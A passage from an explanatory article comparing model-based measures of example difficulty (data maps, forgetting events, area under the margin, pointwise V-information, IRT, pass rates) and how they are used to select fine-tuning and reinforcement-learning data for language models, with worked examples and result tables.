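| Emotions in forum posts | Data map | 9.28 | 93.53 | 92.60 | 92.37 |
| Acceptability of sentences (8,524 examples) | Confident Learning | 18.38 | 66.35 | 62.62 | 60.96 |
| Acceptability of sentences | Data map | 14.48 | 66.35 | 64.38 | 62.97 |
| Entailment (2,337 examples) | Confident Learning | 35.47 | 64.44 | 65.78 | 52.30 |
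| Entailment | Data map | 10.95 | 64.44 | 64.41 | 58.51 |

Filtering beat training on the full dataset only once, when Confident Learning removed more than a third of the entailment examples. The gain of 1.3 points came from a single run and amounts to about four questions on a test set of roughly 290. Both methods did much better than random removal on this dataset, which suggests that the examples they removed were less useful than average. Shevchenko and Bruches say that both methods beat random removal on all three datasets, but Confident Learning was slightly worse than random on the forum posts.

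On the acceptability dataset, 1,160 of the 1,234 examples removed using the data map had the rarer label, "unacceptable". Some of these labels may be wrong, since people differ on which sentences are acceptable. But a model also tends to give a label low probability because it is rare. Filtering by confidence can therefore remove the most useful training examples, which may be why F1 fell.

Shevchenko and Bruches report that 1.3% of the forum posts and 18.4% of the entailment examples were hard-to-learn, and treat this as a sign of how noisy the labels are. But they counted an example as hard-to-learn if neither its variability nor its confidence was above the median. The average confidence on the forum posts was 0.979, so a post could be "hard-to-learn" while the model gave its label a probability well above 0.9. The filter used a different rule and removed every post with a confidence below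 0.940. The model had probably learned many of those posts without much trouble.

In the paper's setup, data maps and Confident Learning needed about the same amount of training, although the paper describes data maps as needing less computation because Confident Learning requires four models. Each of the four models trained for three epochs on three quarters of the data, equivalent to nine epochs on the full dataset, while the data map took ten. No one has checked the flagged examples by hand, so we don't know how many were mislabelled.

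### What ends up in a "hard" group

When researchers select the hardest examples by a model's loss, they pick mislabelled examples more often than they would by chance, because a model that answers correctly has a high loss when the gold label is wrong. This effect can be large even in a fairly clean dataset.

Suppose a test set has 10,000 questions, 300 of them with wrong gold labels, and a researcher calls the 1,000 questions with the highest loss "hard". If 200 of the wrong labels are in this group, a model that answers every question correctly will score 80% on the hard questions and about 99% on the others. The wrong labels alone cause this gap of 19 points, which would look like a difference in difficulty.

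Wrong labels in a hard training set teach the model wrong answers. This may be why hard-to-learn examples helped on İnce and colleagues' synthetic datasets but hurt Bishnu and Gondoputro's model on SNLI. Anyone who selects examples by loss can check for wrong labels by re-annotating a random sample of the hard group, as Swayamdipta and colleagues did with 50 examples.

Human difficulty labels don't have this problem, because a wrong answer key doesn't change a question's assigned school grade or number of reasoning steps. Questions labelled as hard can still have more label errors, since people make more mistakes on harder questions.

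## What other scores define hardness by a model's behaviour?

Data maps use the average and spread of an example's gold-label probability over one training run. Other scores use how often a model gets an example wrong after getting it right, how far the gold label is ahead of the next best label, how well the model does on examples it did not train on, or how many of several thousand models get a question right. People use all of these to measure difficulty, but an example can be easy by one measure and hard by another.

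### Forgetting events

Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning*, counted how often a model gets an example wrong after having got it right. Checking every example after every update would take too long, so they checked each one only when it came up in a training batch, about once per epoch:

forgetting events = number of times the model is wrong on an example that it got right the previous time

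An example is "unforgettable" if the model gets it right at some point and never gets it wrong afterwards. Examples the model never gets right have no forgetting events either, so a plain count would put them with the easiest ones. Toneva and colleagues therefore rank them as if the model had forgotten them infinitely often.

Example B from the data map had gold-label probabilities of 0.30, 0.75, 0.40, 0.85, 0.45 and 0.85. With two answer options, the model is right whenever this probability is above 0.5, so it learned B three times and forgot it twice. Example D's probabilities only rose, so it has no forgetting events and counts as unforgettable, like the easy example A. The number of forgetting events therefore separates B from D, which a data map cannot do.

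The count is coarse over a short run, because six epochs allow at most three forgetting events. Toneva and colleagues trained networks from scratch for 200 epochs on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training photographs in ten classes, and the ranking of the examples was very stable after 75 epochs. The ranking also depended little on the random seed. The counts from two runs had an average correlation of 0.89, and the totals from two groups of five runs had a correlation of 0.98. In a separate test, about 31% of the CIFAR-10 images were unforgettable with all five seeds, compared with 92% of the digits in MNIST.

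Toneva and colleagues randomly changed the labels of 20% of the CIFAR-10 images. None of the mislabelled images was unforgettable, and they included the most forgotten images. When the researchers instead kept the original labels and added heavy visual noise to 20% of the images, the forgetting counts rose in much the same way. A high count can therefore come from a wrong label or from an image that is nearly impossible to recognise.

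Toneva and colleagues also used the count of forgetting events to shrink the training set. Removing the 30% of CIFAR-10 images with the fewest forgetting events left test accuracy about the same, while removing images at random lowered it quickly. In another test they removed 5,000 images at a time. Accuracy fell more when the model had forgotten the removed images more often, except at the very top of the ranking, where removal did less damage. They suggest that some of the most forgotten images are outliers or have wrong labels.

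### Area under the margin

A forgetting event is all or nothing, so a slip from a probability of 0.51 to 0.49 counts as much as a fall from 0.99 to 0.01. The margin shows how far ahead or behind the gold label is. It is the gold label's logit minus the largest logit among the other labels, and is negative when the model's top answer is wrong. Pleiss, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Mislabeled Data Using the Area Under the Margin Ranking*, average it over the course of training:

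area under the margin = average over epochs of (gold label's logit − largest other logit)

If the logits are 2.0 for entailment, 3.5 for neutral and 0.5 for contradiction, and neutral is the gold label, the margin is 1.5. If the margins in the two earlier epochs were −0.5 and 0.8, the area under the margin is 0.6.

With softmax, the margin is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the gold label's probability to that of the most probable other label. We can therefore calculate the area under the margin for the four two-option examples from their probabilities.

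| Example | Confidence | Variability | Forgetting events | Area under the margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0 | 3.9 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.22 | 2 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.01 | never learned | −3.0 |
| D | 0.62 | 0.36 | 0 | 0.9 |

The area under the margin gives the same order here as confidence (A, D, B, C), but the two orders can differ because confidence cannot exceed 1 and a margin has no upper limit. When the gold-label probability of a two-option question rises from 0.99 to 0.999, confidence barely rises and the margin grows by 2.3.

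With three or more labels, the margin and correctness both depend on how the model divides the remaining probability among the other labels. Suppose two examples both have a gold-label probability of 0.40. In one, the other labels get 0.35 and 0.25, and the margin is 0.13. In the other, they get 0.59 and 0.01, and the margin is −0.39. We would expect the second pattern when the gold label is wrong, because the model would put most of its probability on the right one. The margin may therefore be better than confidence at identifying mislabelled examples.

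### Pointwise V-information

A model can often give a common label a high probability without using the input at all. Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2022), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, correct for this by fine-tuning a model twice. One copy trains on the examples as usual. The other receives an empty text in place of every input, so it can learn only how common each label is. Pointwise V-information (PVI) compares the two on an example that neither trained on:

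PVI = log₂ p(gold label, given the input) − log₂ p(gold label, given an empty input)

PVI is measured in bits, and V stands for the family of models in use, such as all the models that fine-tuning BERT can produce. A high PVI means an easy example. A PVI of zero means the input did not help the model, and a negative PVI means the model would have done better without it.

In SNLI the three labels are about equally common, so the model without inputs gives each a probability of about one third. If the ordinary model gives the umbrella pair's gold label a probability of 0.60, the PVI is log₂(0.60 / 0.33), or about 0.85 bits. The highest possible value is 1.58 bits, and a gold-label probability of 0.05 gives −2.74 bits.

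The correction matters more when one label is much more common than another. Suppose 90% of the sentences in a dataset are labelled "acceptable" and 10% "unacceptable", and the model gives the correct label a probability of 0.80 for one sentence of each kind. The PVI is 3.0 bits for the "unacceptable" sentence and −0.17 bits for the "acceptable" one, although the model is right about both. Confidence would be the same for both. On the Russian acceptability data in the last section, almost all the sentences removed by a confidence filter had the rarer label. A PVI filter would probably have removed fewer of them.

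The average PVI over a dataset is its V-information, which measures how much a given kind of model can learn about the labels from the inputs. Ethayarajh and colleagues illustrate this with encrypted text, which keeps all the information in the original sentence but in a form a language model can't use. V-information also allows comparisons between whole datasets. SNLI has more usable information for BERT than MultiNLI does, so it is easier for BERT.

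Some of the pairs with the lowest PVI in SNLI's test set have wrong labels. In one, the premise describes a woman laughing, the hypothesis says she is not laughing, and the gold label is entailment. Its PVI of −7.9 corresponds to a gold-label probability of about 0.001.

Ethayarajh and colleagues also report that BERT's answers start to be wrong at a PVI of about 0.5 on SNLI, MultiNLI and CoLA, a set of sentences labelled as grammatical or not. For SNLI and MultiNLI, this follows mostly from how PVI is calculated. With three equally common labels, an answer must be right if the gold label's probability is above one half (a PVI of 0.58) and wrong if it is below one third (a PVI of 0), so answers have to switch from right to wrong somewhere between those two PVI values.

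PVI depends on when training stops. In the SNLI experiments, V-information on the test set had fallen to its lowest point by the tenth epoch, but accuracy had declined only slightly. This happened because the models became less certain of correct answers before they started getting them wrong. BERT's PVI scores after one epoch correlated at 0.91 with those after two epochs and at 0.76 with those after ten.

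### The MDL score

Minimum description length (MDL) measures how many bits it takes to send a dataset's gold labels to someone who has only the inputs. The sender and receiver have the same model and train it on the labels sent so far. A label to which this model gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits to send, so labels the model can predict take few bits. The description length is the total number of bits, and it is larger for harder datasets. Ethayarajh and colleagues point out that this total depends on the order in which the labels are sent, and they consider this a reason not to use it to measure dataset difficulty.

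Hase and colleagues keep the growing amounts of training data but compute something simpler. They set aside 1,000 questions each from ARC and GSM8K, 900 for training and 100 for validation. They then trained four models of about 7 billion parameters (Falcon, Mistral, Persimmon and the first Llama) on 5, 20, 80, 340 and 900 of these questions. For each question outside the set-aside group, they recorded the probability that each trained model gave the gold label:

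MDL score = average of p(gold label) over the five training sizes and the four models

Suppose one model gives a question's gold label probabilities of 0.02, 0.18, 0.75, 0.85 and 0.95 as the training set grows, which average 0.55. If the averages for the other three models are 0.65, 0.40 and 0.50, the MDL score is the mean of all four averages, 0.525.

Despite its name, this score is an average confidence, not a code length. A high score means an easy question, while a long code means a hard one. Two questions can also have the same score but different code lengths. A question with a probability of 0.55 at every size has the same average for that model as the question above, but its average code length is 0.86 bits instead of 1.77, because the logarithm penalises the early 0.02 heavily.

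The MDL score is close to the confidence on a data map, since both average the gold-label probability over a series of increasingly trained models. A data map follows one model through repeated passes over the same examples, including the one it scores. The MDL score uses models trained on more and more examples but never on the example being scored, so memorising the answer during fine-tuning cannot raise the score. The variation in this probability across training sizes could serve as a counterpart to variability, but the MDL score uses only the average.

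Training four models on five amounts of data takes 20 runs, but these need little compute. Hase and colleagues either trained only a simple classifier on a model's internal representations or used QLoRA, which keeps the model's own parameters fixed and trains small additions to them. For their experiments with prompts, they did no training and used the probabilities that the four pretrained models gave the gold labels. This is the only version of the score available for MMLU and for StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no trivia questions, and it does not involve increasing amounts of training data.

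The MDL score is also unreliable when the questions are too hard for the models that produce it. The 7-billion-parameter models had extremely high loss on GSM8K, so Hase and colleagues left the MDL score for that dataset out of their comparison of difficulty measures, because they consider it valid only for a reasonably good model. If every question gets a probability close to zero, the differences between those probabilities are unlikely to mean much.

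### Item response theory difficulty

Item response theory (IRT) comes from educational testing, where it estimates the difficulty of exam questions and the ability of students from the same set of answers. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, treat language models as the students. They use the simplest version, the Rasch model, which gives each model one ability and each question one difficulty:

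P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

A model with an ability of 1 has a probability of 0.73 of answering a question of difficulty 0 correctly and 0.27 of answering one of difficulty 2 correctly. When ability equals difficulty, the probability is one half. Fitting the Rasch model means finding the abilities and difficulties that best explain which models answered which questions correctly.

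Kordi and colleagues collected existing results from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of language models, because running thousands of models would have been too expensive. They had answers from between 4,354 and 5,870 models for each of six datasets, including ARC, GSM8K and MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. They fitted each dataset separately and sorted its questions by difficulty into ten equal bins.

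The joint estimate can differ from a plain error rate when different models answer different questions. Suppose strong models with ability 2 answer a question of difficulty 1, while weak models with ability −1 answer a question of difficulty −2. Both groups get their question right 73% of the time, so the questions have the same error rate. The Rasch model can still assign the first question a much higher difficulty, provided that other questions link the two groups.

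This advantage disappears if every model answers every question. The Rasch estimate of a question's difficulty then depends only on how many models got it right, so it ranks the questions in the same order as their error rates. In the leaderboard data, each model probably answered all the questions in any dataset it was tested on. If so, Kordi and colleagues would have got nearly the same ten bins by counting wrong answers, and the bins' value comes more from the large number of models than from the statistical method.

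Many models on a public leaderboard are fine-tuned versions of the same few open-weight models, so thousands of them provide far fewer than thousands of independent measurements of difficulty. Kordi and colleagues acknowledge that the difficulties could change as models improve.

The Rasch model also handles wrong answer keys badly. It assumes that a more able model always has a better chance of being marked correct. But when the key is wrong, better models may be marked wrong more often, because they are more likely to give the true answer. The Rasch model cannot represent this, so it assigns the question a high difficulty.

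### Pass rate and perplexity

Language models usually choose each token at random according to its probability, so the same model can solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. The pass rate uses this:

pass rate = correct attempts / all attempts

If a model solves a problem in 6 of 16 attempts, its pass rate is 0.375, with a standard error of about 0.12. Small numbers of attempts give especially little information about the hardest problems. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time has a 44% chance of failing all 16 attempts, so a pass rate of zero doesn't show that the model can't solve the problem.

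Pass rates suit problems with written solutions, such as those in GSM8K, which have no single gold-label probability. The pass rate estimates the total probability of all the solutions that end in the right answer, and computing it requires only a final answer that a person or program can check. If the model answers a multiple-choice question directly and samples from its unmodified probabilities, the expected pass rate equals the gold label's probability. People often sample at a lower "temperature", which makes likely tokens even more likely and pushes pass rates towards 0 or 1. Lucky guesses also count as passes, so a model that picks at random on a four-option question still passes about a quarter of the time.

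Kordi and colleagues object that model-based scores usually rely on a few models, whose confidence or accuracy can be miscalibrated because models often cannot estimate their own capabilities. This worry is reasonable for confidence but less so for a pass rate, which measures how often the model succeeded. But a pass rate applies only to the model that made the attempts, so it would be a mistake to use it to describe how hard a problem is in general.

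Some scores do not require the model to attempt the question. One such score is perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, which measures how unexpected a text is to a model. If a model gives the four tokens of an answer probabilities of 0.9, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.1, the average loss is 0.83 and the perplexity is 2.3. The survey *Data Optimization for LLMs* (Wu, 2026) lists perplexity, loss, the performance of reference models, and length as the four main kinds of difficulty measure for large language models, and calls measures that rely on repeated training impractical for these models.

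Wu also lists perplexity as a measure of data quality, since noisy text tends to be unexpected, but warns that high perplexity can also reflect an unfamiliar subject. A text with high perplexity might therefore be difficult, badly written or unusual, much as a low-confidence example may be difficult, disputed or mislabelled.

### What each score requires

The last column of the table shows whether the models had trained on the example before or during scoring, counting only fine-tuning.

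| Score | Gold label needed | Training needed | Number of models | Whose behaviour | Seen or unseen examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence and variability | Yes | One full run | One | Usually the model of interest | Seen |
| Forgetting events | Yes | One full run | One | The model of interest or a smaller one | Seen |
| Area under the margin | Yes | One full run | One | Usually the model of interest | Seen |
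| Pointwise V-information | Yes | Two full runs | One, trained twice | The same type as the model of interest | Unseen |
| MDL score | Yes | 20 small runs, or none | Four | Other, smaller models | Unseen |
| IRT difficulty | Yes, to mark answers | None | Thousands | Other models | Unseen |
| Pass rate | Yes, a final answer | None | Usually one | Any model | Either |

All seven scores need a gold label or an answer key. The "unseen" test questions may have appeared in the models' pretraining data, a possibility that Hase and colleagues and Kordi and colleagues both say they cannot rule out. A question that many models have memorised will have a low IRT difficulty, even if it would otherwise take a lot of reasoning.

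Scores that require unseen examples are harder to apply to a training set, because the model must not have trained on the examples it scores. One solution is to divide the training set into, say, five parts and score each part with a model trained on the other four. For PVI, this takes ten training runs instead of two.

The scores also reflect different ideas of difficulty. Ethayarajh and colleagues criticise IRT because it does not formally relate a dataset's difficulty to the model under evaluation. Kordi and colleagues, by contrast, criticise PVI because it depends on a particular class of models and doesn't measure the task's intrinsic difficulty. Someone choosing training data for one model has reason to prefer that model's own scores, but scores from a large group of models would be better for dividing a benchmark into easy and hard parts for many future models.

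### How well the scores agree

The most direct comparison between PVI and data maps uses SNLI's test set and DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. Ethayarajh and colleagues recorded the model's predictions on the test pairs after every epoch to build a data map of examples the model had not trained on, then coloured each point by its PVI. PVI closely follows confidence on this map. Average PVI was highest for the most easy-to-learn tenth of the pairs, lowest for the most hard-to-learn tenth, and in between for the most ambiguous tenth. They give no correlation coefficient, so it is hard to say how often the two scores disagree on individual pairs.

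Much of the agreement between the two methods follows from their definitions, although Ethayarajh and colleagues call them "orthogonal perspectives" on difficulty. When labels are equally common, PVI is a rescaled version of the gold-label probability at one point in training, and confidence is the average of that probability over all epochs. They should differ mainly on examples that the model learned late. If D were a test example, its last probability of 0.97 would give a PVI of 0.96 bits, close to A's 0.99, while its confidence of 0.62 is close to B's.

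Forgetting counts and margins also agree in part. Toneva and colleagues averaged each CIFAR-10 image's margin over the moments when the model forgot it. This average had a rank correlation of −0.74 with the number of forgetting events, so images the model forgot often also tended to be ones it got wrong by a wide margin. The number of forgetting events correlated less strongly, at 0.56, with how late the model first learned an image.

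How well different models agree on the same score depends on the dataset. Ethayarajh and colleagues calculated PVI with four pretrained models of similar size: BERT, DistilBERT, BART and GPT-2. On SNLI, the correlations between models were above 0.80, not far below the 0.88 to 0.90 between runs of BERT with different seeds. On CoLA, the correlations between models were only 0.40 to 0.65. They attribute the lower agreement to CoLA containing less information the models can use, which makes the scores noisier.

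There is less evidence about models of very different sizes. Toneva and colleagues found reasonably strong agreement between a small image network and a much larger one on which images were unforgettable. Hase and colleagues found that a 70-billion-parameter model was less accurate on questions that the 7-billion-parameter models had scored as hard. Kordi and colleagues tested Qwen3 models, which they had not used to estimate the IRT difficulties, and found that accuracy fell steadily across ten bins from easiest to hardest. These last two results are averages over large groups of questions, so a new model could still find many individual questions much easier or harder than their scores suggest.

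## How is model-defined hardness used to choose training data for large language models?

A data map requires a small set of labels, several epochs of training, and an extra training run. People who fine-tune large language models often have none of these, so they measure hardness using the loss on each token, the training record of a much smaller model, scores for competing answers, or the share of a model's attempts that succeed.

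### What breaks

A written answer has no single gold-label probability, and averaging the loss over its tokens can make a hard example look easy. Suppose a model trains on the solution "Tom has 3 boxes of 12 pens, so he has 36 pens", which has 13 tokens, counting the comma. If the model gives "36" a probability of 0.05 and every other token 0.9, the average loss is 0.33, the same as if every token had a probability of 0.72, even though the model would probably get the answer wrong.

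Data maps also work poorly with short training runs. After a single epoch, a data map has one probability per example, so every example has a variability of zero. Three epochs are common for instruction data, so correctness can take only four values. Making the map also takes as much computation as the training it is meant to improve, which is why Wu calls difficulty measures based on repeated training impractical for these models.

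Data maps still work on training data written by a language model when the answers are labels. Lago and colleagues compared maps of data written by Gemma 27B, an open-weight model, with maps of human-written data for the same tasks. The maps looked alike for film reviews and part-of-speech tagging. For a task with several labels per text, Gemma's data had no hard-to-learn region, and for parsing it had no easy-to-learn region.

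### Following the loss of single tokens

Checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at intervals during training, can substitute for epochs. *Rho-1* (2024) continues pretraining a 1-billion-parameter model on 15 billion tokens of mathematical web text and saves a checkpoint after every billion tokens. At each checkpoint, it measures the loss on about 320,000 tokens that the model did not train on.

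The loss stayed high throughout training for 11% of these tokens, much like hard-to-learn examples on a data map. It rose for another 12% and fell or stayed low for the rest. Many of the tokens whose loss stayed low or high overall still fluctuated a lot, so a token's loss at any one checkpoint is a noisy measure of its difficulty.

*Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) reports a tidier pattern, in which a token's loss drops from high to low over a fairly short stretch of training, and different tokens drop at very different times. These tokens resemble example D from the data map, which the model learned late and did not forget. But the plotted tokens are five "high-signal" cases from each of ten stages of training, so they show the clearest drops and may not be typical.

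Other scores need only one model and no training record. *Instruction-following difficulty* (IFD) compares how predictable a response is with and without its instruction:

IFD = perplexity of the response given the instruction / perplexity of the response alone

If a response has a perplexity of 6 alone and 2 after the instruction, its instruction-following difficulty (IFD) is 0.33. If the perplexity is 2 both times, the IFD is 1. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) uses both perplexity and IFD to measure a sample's difficulty. A larger IFD means that the instruction helps the model less. The formula is close to pointwise V-information, since the negative logarithm of IFD is the information per token that the instruction provides, but IFD doesn't require the two fine-tuning runs. It shares a weakness with earlier measures, because a response that ignores its instruction also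 gets a high IFD.

### Training records from a small model

A small model can produce the training record with much less compute. Yang, Mishra and colleagues (2024), in *SmallToLarge (S2L)*, fine-tuned the 70-million-parameter model Pythia-70M and recorded its loss on every training example at regular intervals. They then grouped examples with similar loss trajectories into 100 clusters and drew the same number at random from each. If a cluster had too few examples, they took all of them and divided the shortfall among the larger clusters.

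Suppose three clusters contain 50, 200 and 750 examples and the budget is 300 examples. The method takes 50, 125 and 125 examples, while a random sample would contain about 15, 60 and 225. The method therefore favours examples with unusual trajectories, whether they are easy or hard. A trajectory also keeps the order of the losses, which a data map discards, so examples B and D would probably end up in different clusters.

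The main test used MathInstruct, a collection of 262,040 mathematics questions with worked answers. The table shows the results for Phi-2, a model with 2.7 billion parameters, after training on 50,000 selected examples. The averages cover six test sets, three of them from outside MathInstruct.

| Training data | GSM8K (%) | MATH (%) | Average of six tests (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.4 | 16.1 | 38.5 |
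| Random | 67.9 | 30.1 | 54.1 |
| Lowest confidence | 61.7 | 24.7 | 54.3 |
| Middle perplexity | 66.4 | 29.5 | 52.5 |
| Loss-trajectory clusters | 69.1 | 32.6 | 57.3 |
| All 262,040 examples | 68.3 | 32.6 | 57.7 |

Choosing the lowest-confidence examples worked about as well as choosing at random, and choosing those with middling perplexity worked slightly worse. Sampling evenly from the clusters beat random sampling by 3.2 points. The benefit therefore seems to come from covering many kinds of training behaviour rather than from picking a particular level of difficulty. Yang and colleagues also found that examples in the same cluster tended to share a topic.

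Yang and colleagues kept the number of training steps fixed in this experiment, so the model saw each selected example about 16 times, compared with three times for the full dataset. This reduced the amount of data but not the computation. In another experiment they halved both the data and the training time. Phi-3-mini then did as well as with the full data (65.4% against 65.2%), but Llama-2-7B lost 2.2 points on average, and its accuracy on one set of equation problems fell from 50.2% to 31.9%. They did not include a randomly chosen half for comparison, so it is unclear how much the clusters contributed.

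The method relies on the small and large models grouping examples in a similar way, but the same examples need not be hard for both. Yang and colleagues show that examples that cluster together on Pythia-70M also have similar trajectories on Pythia-2.8B, even where the trends differ between the two models. *Smaller Language Models are capable of selecting Instruction-Tuning Training Data* (2024) makes the stronger claim that difficulty itself carries over from small models to large ones. In its experiments, a 350-million-parameter model selected useful data for a 13-billion-parameter one, and agreement between the small and large models improved as the small model's size increased.

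If mislabelled examples have distinctive trajectories, they may form a small cluster of their own, and equal sampling would then select a larger share of them than random sampling would. The MathInstruct experiments do not address this risk.

### Maps of preference data

Preference data can rank several responses to the same instruction, and training methods such as DPO and SimPO use it to make the preferred responses more likely than the rejected ones. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis*, borrow the layout of a data map for such data, but the axes measure different things:

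quality = average score of the responses to an instruction

variability = variance of those scores

The scores come from a language model acting as judge, a reward model trained on earlier preferences, or the similarity of each response to a reference answer by GPT-4o. One instruction in the dataset asks for only the name of the singer of a song in the film *Overboard*. Its four responses score 0.22, 1.0, 0.08 and 0.11, which gives a quality of 0.35 and a variability of 0.14.

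Nothing here depends on how the trained model behaves from epoch to epoch. Variability also has nearly the opposite meaning from the original data maps, where high variability marks examples that are ambiguous to the model. Here, high variability means one response is obviously better, and low variability means the choice is difficult.

Lee and colleagues first set aside the third of the data with the highest variability, then split the rest into high and low quality. They expected the instructions with several good, similar responses to be the most useful. The table shows AlpacaEval win rates for LLaMA-3-8B trained on UltraFeedback. AlpacaEval is an automatic test of how well models follow instructions, and UltraFeedback is a dataset with four responses per instruction.

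| Training data | DPO (%) | SimPO (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 3.95 | 3.95 |
| Random third | 13.47 | 4.90 |
| High variability | 8.59 | 4.23 |
| Low variability, low quality | 11.55 | 5.17 |
| Low variability, high quality | 17.73 | 25.24 |
| All data | 18.19 | 17.54 |

The 25.24% under SimPO is the most striking figure but hard to interpret. Training on a random third of the data with SimPO barely changed the model, so SimPO may have needed more data or different settings to work on the other subsets. Lee and colleagues describe a repeat with three random seeds as a SimPO experiment, but its figures match the DPO results. In that repeat, the high-quality third scored 16.8% on AlpacaEval against 13.2% for a random third, a clear gain. On the two other benchmarks, the win rates of the two subsets differed by less than one standard deviation.

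Gains were smaller in other experiments. With Mistral-7B and DPO, the high-quality third had the lowest AlpacaEval score of the four subsets, although all four scores were between 6.6% and 7.2%. With Preference-Dissection, a dataset with two responses per instruction and human labels, no subset improved the model much.

The map can also flag suspicious labels by comparing the dataset's ratings with the computed scores. For the song question, the only response that gave the correct name, LaVern Baker, and nothing else was rated 2.75, while a response that named Cher and went on to answer a different question was rated 3.25. Evidence that the method finds such errors reliably is mixed. Replacing the suspicious labels with ones based on the computed scores improved results on the MT-Bench benchmark under DPO (from 25.6% to 28.8%) but worsened them under SimPO (from 30.9% to 28.1%).

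### Pass rates in reinforcement learning

Hardness matters in a more direct way when models learn by trial and error. In reinforcement learning on verifiable problems, a model attempts a problem several times, a program checks each final answer, and a correct attempt earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. Training then makes the better attempts more likely. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used method, compares each attempt with the others on the same problem:

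advantage = reward − average reward of the group

GRPO makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and attempts with a negative advantage less likely. For a group of eight attempts, the average reward is the problem's pass rate p, and the variance of the rewards is p(1 − p).

| Correct attempts out of 8 | Variance p(1 − p) | Advantage of a correct attempt | Advantage of a wrong attempt |
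|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | none | 0 |
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.875 | −0.125 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 7 | 0.11 | 0.125 | −0.875 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | none |

If all eight attempts at a problem succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from it. *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026) notes that training programs typically drop such groups before the update. The most informative problems are those the model solves about half the time.

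This resembles the ambiguous region of a data map, but it is closer to the within-epoch term that Seedat and colleagues proposed, which is also an average of p(1 − p).

*SPEED-RL* (2025) derives a similar result for the gradient, the direction in which training shifts the parameters. For GRPO and several other common methods, the gradient's signal-to-noise ratio falls sharply as a problem's pass rate approaches 0% or 100%, so attempts at such problems mostly add noise.

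Several methods now use pass rates to decide how to allocate attempts. *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026) proposes making a few trial attempts at each problem, then using the remaining attempts only on problems whose pass rate falls within a set range. *PivotRL* (2026) applies the idea to agents, which are models that act over many turns. It keeps the turns where some attempts succeed, others fail, and the average reward is low. *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* changes the pass rate itself by having the model continue from part of an earlier attempt. This supplies steps the model would have missed on hard problems and makes it recover from a mistake on easy ones.

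### Training on the hardest problems

Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025), in *Hard Examples Are All You Need*, got their best results from the hardest problems, although the variance argument favours problems of middling difficulty. They measured pass rates before training, with five attempts per problem on GSM8K and ten on Tracking Shuffled Objects, which tests tracking who holds what after a series of swaps. They then ran GRPO on a tenth of the problems, choosing the hardest, the easiest, those near the median, or a random sample. The table shows the change in test accuracy in percentage points.

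| Task | Model | Easiest | Median | Hardest | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Qwen3-4B | 3.5 | 26.7 | 34.2 | 29.5 |
| GSM8K | Qwen3-14B | 8.3 | 24.3 | 39.4 | 34.9 |
| GSM8K | Phi-4 | 14.9 | 28.5 | 37.3 | 36.2 |
| GSM8K | Llama-3.1-8B | 36.5 | 39.4 | 40.3 | 39.4 |
| Shuffled Objects | Qwen3-4B | 0.8 | −3.2 | 13.6 | −1.6 |
| Shuffled Objects | Qwen3-14B | 3.2 | 10.1 | 22.4 | 12.5 |
| Shuffled Objects | Phi-4 | 29.6 | 28.8 | 32.8 | 28.8 |

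Pikus and colleagues stress the gap in accuracy between training on the hardest problems and training on the easiest, which exceeds 30 points in some cases. The gap between the hardest problems and a random sample matters more to anyone choosing data, and on GSM8K it is only 1 to 5 points. The hardest tenth beat the random tenth in all seven comparisons, so the advantage is probably real, but its size is less certain. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, estimates that detecting a 5-point difference takes about 16 training runs per condition when accuracy varies by about 5 points between runs. Pikus and colleagues' tables give one figure per condition, and their Shuffled Objects results come from 12 training problems and 125 test problems.

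To explain the result, Pikus and colleagues counted how often a group of attempts had mixed outcomes during training. For Qwen3-4B on GSM8K, this happened in 34% of updates on the hardest problems and 4% on the easiest. Across models and subsets, this share accounted for about two thirds of the variation in improvement (R² = 0.66). It cannot be the whole explanation, because for both Qwen3 models and Phi-4 on GSM8K, the median problems had mixed outcomes more often than the random ones, yet training on the median problems helped less.

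The "hardest" problems here may still be well within the model's reach even if all five attempts failed, especially in grade-school mathematics, and their true pass rate can rise towards one half during training. The same strategy would fail on problems that are out of reach. *POPE* (2026) finds that training stalls when every attempt at a problem fails, even with larger batches of problems or longer training. It also warns that a tight limit on answer length can make a problem look harder than it is, because the model runs out of room before finishing.

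The method of Pikus and colleagues saves training computation but not annotation, because calculating pass rates for the whole pool requires already having the answers. They nevertheless present their results as advice on which examples to annotate under a limited budget.

The Qwen3-4B models were also tested on a 15-question AIME exam from 2025, as an out-of-distribution test. The model trained on the hardest problems solved six questions (40.0%) at least once in eight attempts, and the untrained model solved five (33.3%).

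The effect of more attempts per problem may also depend on how hard the training problems are. According to *Difficulty-Adaptive Tree-Structured Policy Optimization for Expanding Reasoning Coverage in RLVR* (2026), more attempts can lower test performance when the training problems are easy, because the model perfects a few solution templates and still can't solve harder problems. When the training problems are hard, more attempts improve performance by giving the model more chances to find a valid solution.

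### When a teacher model supplies the signal

The argument for choosing problems with middling pass rates assumes a reward that only separates right answers from wrong ones, so it may not hold for other kinds of training. In on-policy distillation, a student model writes its own solutions and a stronger teacher model scores every token. Training makes a token more likely if the teacher gives it a higher probability than the student does, and less likely otherwise. This does not require knowing whether the final answer is right.

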